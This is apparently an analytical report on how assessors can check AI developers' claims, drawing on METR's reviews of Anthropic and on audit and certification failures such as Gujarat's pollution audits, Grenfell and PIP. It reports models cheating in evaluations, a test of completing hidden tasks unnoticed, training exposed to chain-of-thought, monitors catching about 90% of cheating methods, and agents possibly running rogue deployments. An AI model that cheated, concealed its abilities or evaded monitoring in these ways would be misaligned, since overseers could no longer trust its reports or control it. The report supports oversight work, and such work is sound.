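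For the March review, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its replies, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems with an experiment that measured how well the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention. The problems meant that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

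### Drawing records at random

Original records can contradict what people say in good faith. An assessor can rarely read all the records, but can draw a definite conclusion about the rest from a random sample.

If 5% of a very large set of records are faulty, each record an assessor draws at random has a 0.95 chance of being sound. The chance that 59 in a row are sound is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.048, and it is lower still if more than 5% are faulty. An assessor who draws 59 records and finds no fault can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the set are faulty. The 95% means that the method would pass a set with 5% or more faulty records less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that fewer than 5% of this developer's records are faulty, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

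The rarer the fault, the more records the assessor needs:

| Fault rate to rule out | Records needed, with no fault found |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one of the 59 records is faulty, the assessor can rule out only a fault rate of about 8% or higher. To rule out a rate of 5% or higher with one fault, it would have needed a sample of 93.

Anthropic has since disclosed an error that such a sample could have caught. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error let the scoring code see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, the separate attempts at tasks from which a model learns. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that reading 100 random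 inputs to the scoring code would probably have caught the error. At a fault rate of 8%, a sample of 100 would miss it about once in 4,000 attempts. Whoever read the sample would also have to know that written reasoning should not be there, and Redwood thought that Anthropic might not have made this clear to its staff. An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

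The calculation covers only the records in the pool. If a developer has 10,000 records and withholds the 1,000 faulty ones, any sample from the remaining 9,000 will contain no faulty records. A pool can also be incomplete by accident or because the assessor defined it too narrowly. Anthropic's 8% error occurred only in office work, the use of on-screen software, and a small group of science and mathematics tasks, so an assessor who sampled only programming tasks would have missed it.

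Sometimes the records an assessor would sample omit the faulty cases. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse did not run on conversations that contractors held with its models to rate them. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An assessor who sampled the filter logs for that period could have read thousands of entries without finding one of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. They were found only in the raw transcripts, which Anthropic kept elsewhere.

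An assessor can protect itself by finding out from another source how many records there should be. If the contractors' invoices show 133 million exchanges and the filter logs contain none of them, the assessor can see the gap without reading any conversations.

### Confirmation from outsiders

Auditors often check how much cash a company holds by writing to its bank, which replies directly to them. They call this external confirmation, and International Standard on Auditing 505 covers it. The auditor chooses whom to ask and controls the correspondence, because a company that handled the letters could change the reply.

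The wording of an auditor's request affects how much the reply proves. If the letter asks a bank to agree that the balance is $3 million, a busy clerk may sign it without checking. If the letter leaves the amount blank, the clerk has to look it up. Requests that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees provide weaker evidence, since silence may mean that nobody opened the letter. If management refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must ask why, consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and look for other evidence.

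AI assessors have no equivalent routine, though METR did something similar in 2025. Anthropic allowed METR to speak to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4. Apollo could describe its own tests but could not confirm how Anthropic had trained the model or what had changed since.

Anthropic's compute estimates illustrate how much of a developer's claim an outsider could confirm. A developer might claim a twelvefold increase in effective compute, from three times as much computing and algorithms that are four times as efficient. If the developer rents its computers, the company that owns them could confirm the threefold increase from its bills. That company would know nothing about the algorithms, so the assessor would still have only the developer's word for their efficiency. The assessor could also compare the bills with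 the training logs. If the developer paid for computing that the logs don't account for, it may have done a training run that nobody had mentioned.

### Direct tests

An assessor who can test the system directly does not need to rely on anyone's account of how it works. Redwood Research suggests a test for the problem that Anthropic kept encountering. The tester takes a random sample of training episodes and changes only the written reasoning in each. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the scoring program is using the reasoning. This test would reveal the fault even if every engineer at the company believed it did not exist. The assessor would have to test the version of the scoring program that was used to train the model, because the developer might have fixed the program since.

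Testing a safeguard usually means giving it cases where the assessor already knows the right answer. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring this way, using its own collection of bad behaviour by AI agents. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided that the collection did not match what the monitors were meant to detect, and recommended that Anthropic test them against known incidents instead. By April 2026, Anthropic had run a key part of its training monitor on a set of known cheating methods and found that it reliably detected about 90% of them. This result is much more informative than a statement that monitoring was in place, although Anthropic chose the examples and scored the results itself. An assessor could repeat the test with examples that Anthropic had never seen.

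Tests can also contradict a developer's general description of a model. Anthropic wrote that its efforts to give Opus 4.6 a good character had been largely effective. METR had separately measured the model's time horizon and found 19 runs in which it cheated, compared with five for the previous model. However, METR had used different software and detection methods for the two models. METR mostly accepted Anthropic's statement but concluded that the company's own alignment tests might have missed other bad behaviour.

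An assessor who only reviews a developer's argument tests the claims the developer chose to make. METR began to go beyond such reviews in February 2026 with a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published its own assessment as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Corrections after the review

Some errors surface only after the assessor has finished. Anthropic's 8% error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic disclosed it about five weeks after METR completed its March review of that model's risk report. The disclosure was in a document about a different model, which someone relying on the March review would have needed to read to learn of the error.

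In August, Anthropic revised its account again in a new risk report. It estimated that scoring had been exposed to written reasoning in 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview and 0.2% of those used for Opus 4.6, and it listed four more models with the same problem. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* and calls them lower bounds. They may not measure quite the same thing as the 8% figure from April. Anthropic also admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were fixed before it found more.

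Anthropic has corrected its account of the same subject several times, starting with the answer it gave METR in 2025. A new statement from Anthropic that the written reasoning is free of training pressure should therefore carry little weight until someone has sampled the records or run Redwood's test. These corrections are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's other claims. Redwood Research notes that the company did not rely heavily on written reasoning in its case for safety and probably took more care over the parts that mattered more.

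The discovery of the unfiltered contractor conversations led Anthropic to correct its risk rating as well as a fact. It had rated the relevant risk from its models "very low" in February 2026 and raised this to "low" in August. A search of the transcripts had found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web quotes Anthropic as seeing "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". METR's May review had not covered the sections on biological and chemical weapons, so its agreement with Anthropic did not extend to this rating.

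A lack of published corrections is not a reason to trust a developer more, because the developer may have looked less hard for errors than Anthropic, which searched for these errors and disclosed them. A relying party can ask the developer to tell the assessor whenever it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong, and ask the assessor to publish the correction alongside the original assurance.

### A developer that sets out to deceive

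All the errors in METR's reviews appear to have been honest mistakes, but METR said that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. It had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims. A developer acting in bad faith could prepare consistent answers to the follow-up questions, so one interview would be unlikely to expose it.

The best reply to this is that specific answers make lying riskier when staff can see them. An employee who knows better can recognise a false answer, just as they could recognise any false assertion in METR's table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A manager who writes one has to count on no such employee objecting, now or after leaving for a competitor.

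How much staff interviews deter a developer from misdescribing its system depends on whether employees feel free to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is right, an employee who has read about the case may well hesitate to contradict an employer in front of an assessor. Before any interviews begin, an assessor should therefore get the developer to state in writing what staff may discuss, and give staff a way to make contact that the developer cannot monitor.

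Silence from staff is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR asked in 2025 whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risk. That answer came from the company itself, and employees could report only what they had noticed. The scoring error went unnoticed through the training of several models, so every employee could have read a statement that no such error existed without objecting.

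## How false descriptions get past assessors

False descriptions are harder to catch when the party under review profits from them or when the assessor would lose business by objecting. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India measured how much auditors' incentives matter.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and boiler gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. The scheme had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

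Regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

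The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 at random for a reformed system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
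- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees an audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The table gives the results for soot and dust in boiler gases.

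| Share of readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors working for the factories reported that 93% of the factories were within the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings at these factories as within the limit, compared with about 56% of the repeat readings. The difference of 29 percentage points measures false reporting, and the reform cut it by 23 points, or about 80%.

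In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. But the reform did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the reformed system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the readings' typical spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate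 fell to 0.11, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they could not measure how much each part contributed. They noticed, though, that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and an auditor who fears re-checks may still want a reputation for leniency if factories do the hiring.

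A regulator reading one of these reports could not have told from the numbers alone whether the auditor had measured anything. The fee and how the factory had chosen its auditor were better clues. The pattern across many reports was another, because real measurements would not cluster so tightly below a limit.

### The certificates for Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through cladding panels fitted during a refurbishment. The panels had a core of polyethylene, which burns readily, and the insulation behind them was also combustible. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined how these products had obtained their certificates.

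A French subsidiary of the metals company Arconic made the panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a body that manufacturers pay to certify building products, issued a certificate for them in January 2008. In April 2014, Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the tower's cladding contractor, to support the use of the panels.

Builders can rivet such panels flat to a frame or hang them from it as cassettes, which are panels folded into shallow boxes. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. The certificate covered both forms, but its fire classification came from a test on riveted panels. Arconic had also tested cassettes, which performed much worse, and the Inquiry found that the company had kept this from the BBA. The BBA relied on what Arconic sent, but it could have exposed the gap by asking for a fire test report on each form of panel.

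The manufacturer Kingspan supplied a small part of the tower's insulation, a foam board called K15. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* recounts that Kingspan tested K15 in 2005 and then altered it. Wall systems that included the altered board failed fire tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it. Kingspan also concealed the change from the BBA, which issued a certificate in 2008. In 2009, Kingspan obtained a second certificate, this one from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors. It contained false statements and supported the general use of K15 on buildings over 18 metres tall.

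The test's date was the missed sign in this case. A 2005 test can support a 2008 certificate only if the product did not change in between. A certifier can check this by comparing the recipes, or by buying a board from a builders' merchant and testing it.

Celotex, which made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation, manipulated a fire test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall and leaving them out of its description of the wall. The Independent reported that the Inquiry called this "a dishonest scheme". Arconic, whose subsidiary made the tower's cladding panels, rejects the criticism of its own conduct and denies that the subsidiary sold an unsafe product or misled any certification body.

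The Inquiry accepted that Arconic and Kingspan had deceived the BBA. But it also concluded that the BBA and LABC had not examined the manufacturers' information with enough care, rigour or independence, according to The Construction Index. The Inquiry traced the BBA's failure partly to the need to attract and keep customers, the same pressure Gujarat's auditors faced. The BBA could have asked for the missing test report without suspecting a lie. Asking would have forced Arconic to hand over a bad result, invent a good one or explain why it had none.

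### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, told the German certifier TÜV Rheinland that it filled its breast implants with an approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making every implant to the same standard, which allowed PIP to sell throughout the European Union. But PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

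TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined, according to the facts in a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The notice gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone, and Mas admitted to police that he had told them to deceive the inspectors.

The missed sign was in PIP's purchase records. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of approved gel, most of its implants must contain something else. An inspector could notice this without knowing any chemistry. One woman who sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Courts in different countries have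 disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

The PIP case also shows that a certificate can cover less than its readers suppose. A surgeon wants to know what is inside the implant, but TÜV Rheinland had examined the company's procedures, which could look excellent on paper while the factory used the wrong gel.

### The accusations against Delve

In the cases above, a manufacturer deceived its certifier or an auditor was too lenient with its client. Delve, an American start-up accused of fraud, is instead an intermediary that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In December 2025, an email to a few hundred of its customers claimed that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Some of the customers investigated together and published their accusations anonymously in *Delve*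 (deepdelver, 2026).

The accusers allege that Delve drafted the accountants' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. The accusers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and say that 493 were nearly identical.

The alleged fabrication began with the customers' own evidence. According to deepdelver, Delve's software offered each customer ready-made board minutes for meetings that never took place, three ready-made security incidents and the same ten business risks. It also gave customers a public web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. One accuser's page mentioned a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems) that the accuser's company had never done.

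The accusers admit that customers could have noticed some of this at the start. Delve first quoted one customer $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added another certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The customer also adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. On this account, some customers were victims of a bad assurance and also made false representations to their own clients.

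Delve denied the accusations when customers questioned it, and according to deepdelver it has blamed jealous competitors. This account of Delve's defence is hostile and comes from anonymous writers who had fallen out with the company. No court or official body appears to have confirmed the accusations. Similar wording does not prove fraud, because accountants use standard language for much of a SOC 2 report, and honest customers who start from the same templates will end up with similar policies. Identical test results would be much harder to explain, because companies with different staff and software should not all have the same exceptions, or all have none.

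This pattern is visible only across multiple reports. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report can ask the vendor's auditor for the name of another client, get that client's report and compare the sections that should differ.

### What AI companies can remove from an assessment

AI evaluators face a different kind of pressure. METR is funded by donations rather than fees, but it cannot study a company's unreleased models without permission. The terms of that permission affect what the public learns, and METR has been unusually open about them.

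For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish, but none could veto the public report. This improved on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

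Any of the companies could also leave without public notice until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. They could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

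Suppose six companies join a study, and two leave silently after learning that their monitoring does not work. The published report describes the four companies whose monitoring works, and a reader may conclude that the whole industry has the problem under control. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but the terms would have allowed one to leave without any record of its exit.

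METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its choices. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and affected how readily it contested redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting safety comparisons between companies. A cautious assessor might leave out weak claims anyway, but METR's readers now know that the omissions probably favour the companies.

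METR concluded in its report that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

### The terms from August to October 2026

METR's next exercise covered only Anthropic, in more depth. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, described METR's access as "employee-like" and stated that METR would publish the results. After that announcement, neither side could have abandoned the work without the public noticing.

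Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since some competitors would surely read the report closely.

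METR's terms changed during that autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues had started reviewing another part of Anthropic's August risk report before the new arrangement, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

| | February to March 2026 report | October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues | August to October 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
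| Company's power over publication | No veto, but it could leave silently and redact non-public facts | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Mentioned those it thought highly relevant to its conclusions | Stated that there were none | Stated that there were many and described those that mattered to its conclusions |

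The stronger veto in the October review led to no redactions, while the narrower power in the longer assessment led to the removal of most of the best evidence. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Readers therefore need to know both what a company could remove and what it did remove.

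The deeper access did produce a disagreement that readers can see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

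If Brinsa's account is right, the public statement gave Anthropic's best guess truthfully but left out how close it was to the threshold. Only an assessor with access to both the public and private versions could have discovered that, and any assessor with such access should tell readers when the developer expresses less confidence in the private version.

These findings and METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February report count against the idea that METR's need for access has made it timid. But we cannot tell from them how many smaller criticisms METR left out. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than most auditors do, although it accepts free use of models. It meets the operational part less well, because Anthropic could refuse it access next year.

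### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. It calls their handling of sensitive information a "breach of trust" and cites an internal investigation. The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. In response to the complaint about his contact with METR, Korbak says that talking to METR was his job.

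In a letter that Chan reported on for the Associated Press, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies firing them for speaking out.

The two accounts could both be at least partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule by giving an assessor exactly the facts it needed, and it is unclear from the public statements whether anyone did. Readers of an OpenAI assessment most need to know whether staff could speak to the assessor without a manager's approval, which the assessor can state in one sentence of its report.

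### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Another laboratory can check a pollution reading within days using the same instruments, but many questions about AI risk have no such test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. If two evaluators disagreed about such a question, a scheme like Gujarat's could punish an honest difference in method.

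Re-checks would still work for the narrower facts on which many AI assessments depend. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's benchmark tests, or confirm which version of a model customers receive. Somebody other than the developer could choose both evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The companies that have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, however, can choose and pay the auditors themselves.

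Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Their experiment changed fees, among other things, and METR takes no fees. It is reasonable to expect an evaluator who fears losing access to behave somewhat like an auditor who fears losing a client, but the experiment did not test this.

Deception also played a larger part in the certification cases than it may in AI. Arconic, Kingspan and PIP knew facts that would have changed their certificates, so a search for hidden test reports or missing invoices could have exposed the deception. An AI developer may not know whether its model conceals its abilities, and a search of that kind would not reveal it.

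### A checklist of warning signs

Most of these signs come from cases that became notorious because something went wrong, and nobody has counted how often they appear in honest work. A single sign justifies asking the assessor about it, but not making an accusation. If there are several signs and the assessor has no good answers, that is a reason to treat the assurance as little more than the developer's own word.

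| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to ask about an AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The price or the time is too low for the work described. | Gujarat's audits cost less than the measurements. One Delve customer paid $6,000 for a package that was to include 200 hours of testing. | How many people worked on it, and for how many days? |
| Results bunch just on the passing side of a limit. | 73% of the soot and dust readings that Gujarat's factory-hired auditors reported | How close was each score to the danger threshold, and has anyone else repeated it? |
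| The evidence covers one version and the conclusion covers another. | Arconic's riveted panels and cassettes; Kingspan's altered K15 | Which version did the assessor test, and which one do customers use? |
| The assessor sees only the tests that the developer chose to send. | Arconic's cassette results | Did the developer state in writing that it had handed over every relevant test, including failures? |
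| The test set-up contains something that the description omits. | Celotex's fire-resistant boards | Were extra safeguards or instructions active during the test that customers will not have? |
| The developer knows in advance what the assessor will inspect. | TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP | Could the assessor pick tasks and records without notice? |
| Quantities do not add up. | The approved gel that PIP bought and the implants it made | Do the computing bills match the training that the developer described? |
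| Reports on different clients share the same findings. | The accusations against Delve | How does this report differ from the assessor's last one? |
| Nobody ever fails. | Delve's sales staff, according to its accusers, told customers that it had never failed an audit. | Has the assessor ever published an unfavourable conclusion? |
| The assessor needs the developer's goodwill for its next job. | Gujarat's auditors and the BBA needed clients. METR needs access. | Who chose the assessor, who paid, and who decides whether it returns? |
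| The developer can remove findings or withdraw unseen. | METR's February to March 2026 pilot | What could the developer remove, what did it remove, and did any company leave? |
| Staff may fear talking to the assessor. | The disputed dismissals at OpenAI | Did the developer give staff written permission to speak privately? |

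## Who is liable when the description proves false

When an assessor doesn't catch a false description, the relying party usually suffers the loss first. Whether it can recover that loss from the assessor or the developer depends on the law. The prospect of paying gives both of them a reason to get the facts right, but often neither has to pay, especially if the assessor wrote down what it had not checked.

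### Who may sue a careless assessor

A relying party that has no contract with the assessor will often sue for negligent misrepresentation, which makes people liable for carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it. Courts have struggled mainly to decide who is entitled. A report on a public website may have a million readers, and few judges would hold its writer liable to all of them.

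Pennsylvania and many other American states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under it, an assessor owes a duty of care to the people it means to guide, and to a limited group to whom it knows its client will pass the information. The duty covers only financial loss, and only in the transaction the assessor has in mind or one much like it. Someone physically injured by an AI system would have to rely on other rules.

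New York is stricter and requires "near privity", a relationship almost as close as a contractual one. The assessor must know that a particular party will rely on its statement for a particular purpose, and must show that it understands this by some action, such as addressing a letter to that party.

Suppose an evaluator gives a developer a report on a medical chatbot, and a hospital reads the report and buys the chatbot. In New York, the hospital probably cannot sue the evaluator, because the two never dealt with each other. Under section 552, the hospital has a better chance if the evaluator knew that the developer would show the report to prospective hospital buyers. If the evaluator addressed the report to the hospital, the hospital could at least bring a claim under either rule.

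### The forged signatures in *Fortress v. Dechert*

A party that is entitled to sue may still lose. In 2008, the New York lawyer Marc Dreier asked the lender Fortress for a $50 million loan to companies owned by his client Sheldon Solow, a property magnate. Fortress had already made two loans through Dreier, totalling $60 million. This time it wanted an independent law firm to confirm that Solow's companies and Dreier, who was guaranteeing the loan, had completed the formalities that would make it binding. The law firm Dechert gave that opinion, using documents Dreier supplied.

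Fortress wired the money to an account at Dreier's firm. Several months later, the authorities arrested Dreier over a different fraud, and Fortress discovered that he had forged the signatures of Solow's companies, which had never heard of the loan.

Fortress sued Dechert, and a trial judge let the case proceed, but the Appellate Division, First Department, dismissed it in *Fortress Credit Corp. v Dechert LLP* (2011). The court accepted that Fortress and Dechert were in near privity, since Dechert had addressed the opinion letter to Fortress and knew how Fortress would use it. But Dechert had stated in the letter that it assumed the signatures were genuine and the documents authentic, and that it had not investigated the facts, so the court held that its statements were not misrepresentations. Fortress did not allege that it had asked Dechert to check whether the deal was real, and Fortress's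 own lawyers had reviewed the opinion before Fortress accepted it. Dechert also had no reason to suspect a forgery, because Dreier was Solow's lawyer.

Powell reports in *Does the Fortress Decision Offer Any Lessons for Opinion Givers?*, a 2014 article for business lawyers, that the trial judge had complained that Dechert's argument would reduce the letter to "a worthless document". The complaint is understandable, since Fortress wanted to know whether it had a binding loan, and the letter's assurance that it did depended on the signatures being real. But Fortress could see from the letter that nobody had checked the signatures, and it could have checked them by telephoning Solow's office, much as an auditor writes directly to a client's bank.

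Powell thinks the appeal court was right but worries that it took two years and an appeal to reach that result. He suggests that lawyers consider adding more limits to their letters, including a statement that they have had no direct contact with the borrower, if that is true. The suggestion is meant to protect lawyers, but it would have helped Fortress too, because a lender that read "we have dealt only with Mr Dreier" might well have called the borrower.

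### Letters without limits, and limits that fail

A lawyer who omits disclaimers is more exposed to liability, though perhaps less than one would expect. In August 2016, Stephen Seung wrote an opinion letter to a lender called Creif 109, stating that a borrower had the "right, power, and authority" to sign the loan documents. The papers that supposedly created the borrower were fraudulent. Seung included no disclaimers in the letter, and he wrote that he had reviewed those papers and made any other inquiries he thought necessary.

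Creif sued Seung for fraud. In *Lucky of 195 Madison St. Roofing & Contr. Inc. v Creif 109* (2023), the Appellate Division, First Department, refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage, when judges assume that the allegations are true. The court contrasted Seung's letter with Dechert's. Dechert had disclaimed any investigation, while Seung had claimed to have made inquiries and might have known about the fraud.

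In April 2026, a trial judge still dismissed Creif's claim in *Lucky of 195 Madison St. Roofing & Contr. Inc. v CREIF 109* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2026). One reason was that Creif had transferred its rights in the loan, and with them the right to sue, to a related company in 2016. The judge also found no evidence that Seung knew his letter was false. Creif had pointed out that Seung had never met the people behind the borrower, and its expert criticised his diligence. The judge replied that this might support a negligence claim, but another judge had already dismissed that claim because Creif had brought it too late.

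A relying party that discovers a false description several years later may have no claim left, even if the assessor was careless. The time limit for a negligence claim may have passed, and a fraud claim requires proof of what the assessor knew.

Disclaimers can fail when the assessor had reason to doubt what it was told. Around 1980, First Western sold investors forward contracts, agreements to buy or sell securities at a later date. Investors bought them in pairs, cancelled whichever one lost money and deducted the loss from their taxes. The law firm Arvey Hodes wrote three letters advising that the losses were deductible, and said its description of the trading came from First Western's owner, Sidney Samuels. The tax authorities disallowed the deductions, and a court found that the trades were not genuine.

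Two investors sued the law firm in *Kline v. First Western Government Securities*. The firm argued that it had addressed the letters to Samuels, restricted their use to his company, First Western, and never vouched for his facts. In 1992, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to dismiss most of the case before trial. Samuels had testified that the firm designed the forms his company used, so a jury could infer that it knew how the trading worked. Another investor's lawyer had also warned the firm in writing that First Western was using one of the firm's letters to attract customers, a few weeks before the firm issued its third letter.

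The judge compared Arvey Hodes with accountants in an example from the *Restatement*. They label the accounts they prepare "unaudited" and are not liable for errors in them, because nothing they saw suggested a mistake. The firm could not rely on that example if a reasonable firm in its position "would have noticed that something was amiss". A federal appeals court agreed in 1994 that the disclaimers were not a complete defence. The trial judge had dismissed claims about facts the firm had left out, and the appeals court revived them.

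One condition in the letters did protect the firm. The letters applied only to customers who reasonably expected to make a profit apart from the tax savings, and the judge held that investors who had no such expectation could not recover. A hospital would have the same problem if it planned to modify a chatbot but bought it relying on a report that covered only the unmodified version. Those who rely on an assurance know some facts better than the assessor or the developer does, and the assurance protects them only if they meet its conditions.

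### Assessors who may not take management's word

American securities law is much tougher on assessors. A company that sells new shares or bonds to the public files a registration statement describing its business. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material error or omission in this document, generally without proving that anyone was careless. The company is liable even if the error was honest. Its directors, the banks that sell the securities (the underwriters) and any named experts, such as auditors, can avoid liability through the due diligence defence, by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. Experts are liable only for the parts they prepared or certified, and the directors and underwriters may rely on those parts unless they had reason to doubt them.

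*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows what the defence requires. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 with a prospectus that overstated its sales and concealed how many customers were behind on their payments. It went bankrupt the next year. The underwriters' lawyer had asked managers sensible questions but accepted their answers without reading the contracts and minutes that would have contradicted them. The underwriters' defence failed because the judge held that underwriters must make a reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them. The auditors' defence also failed. Their employee had spent about 20 hours looking for changes since the last accounts, and the judge found him "too easily satisfied with glib answers" from managers.

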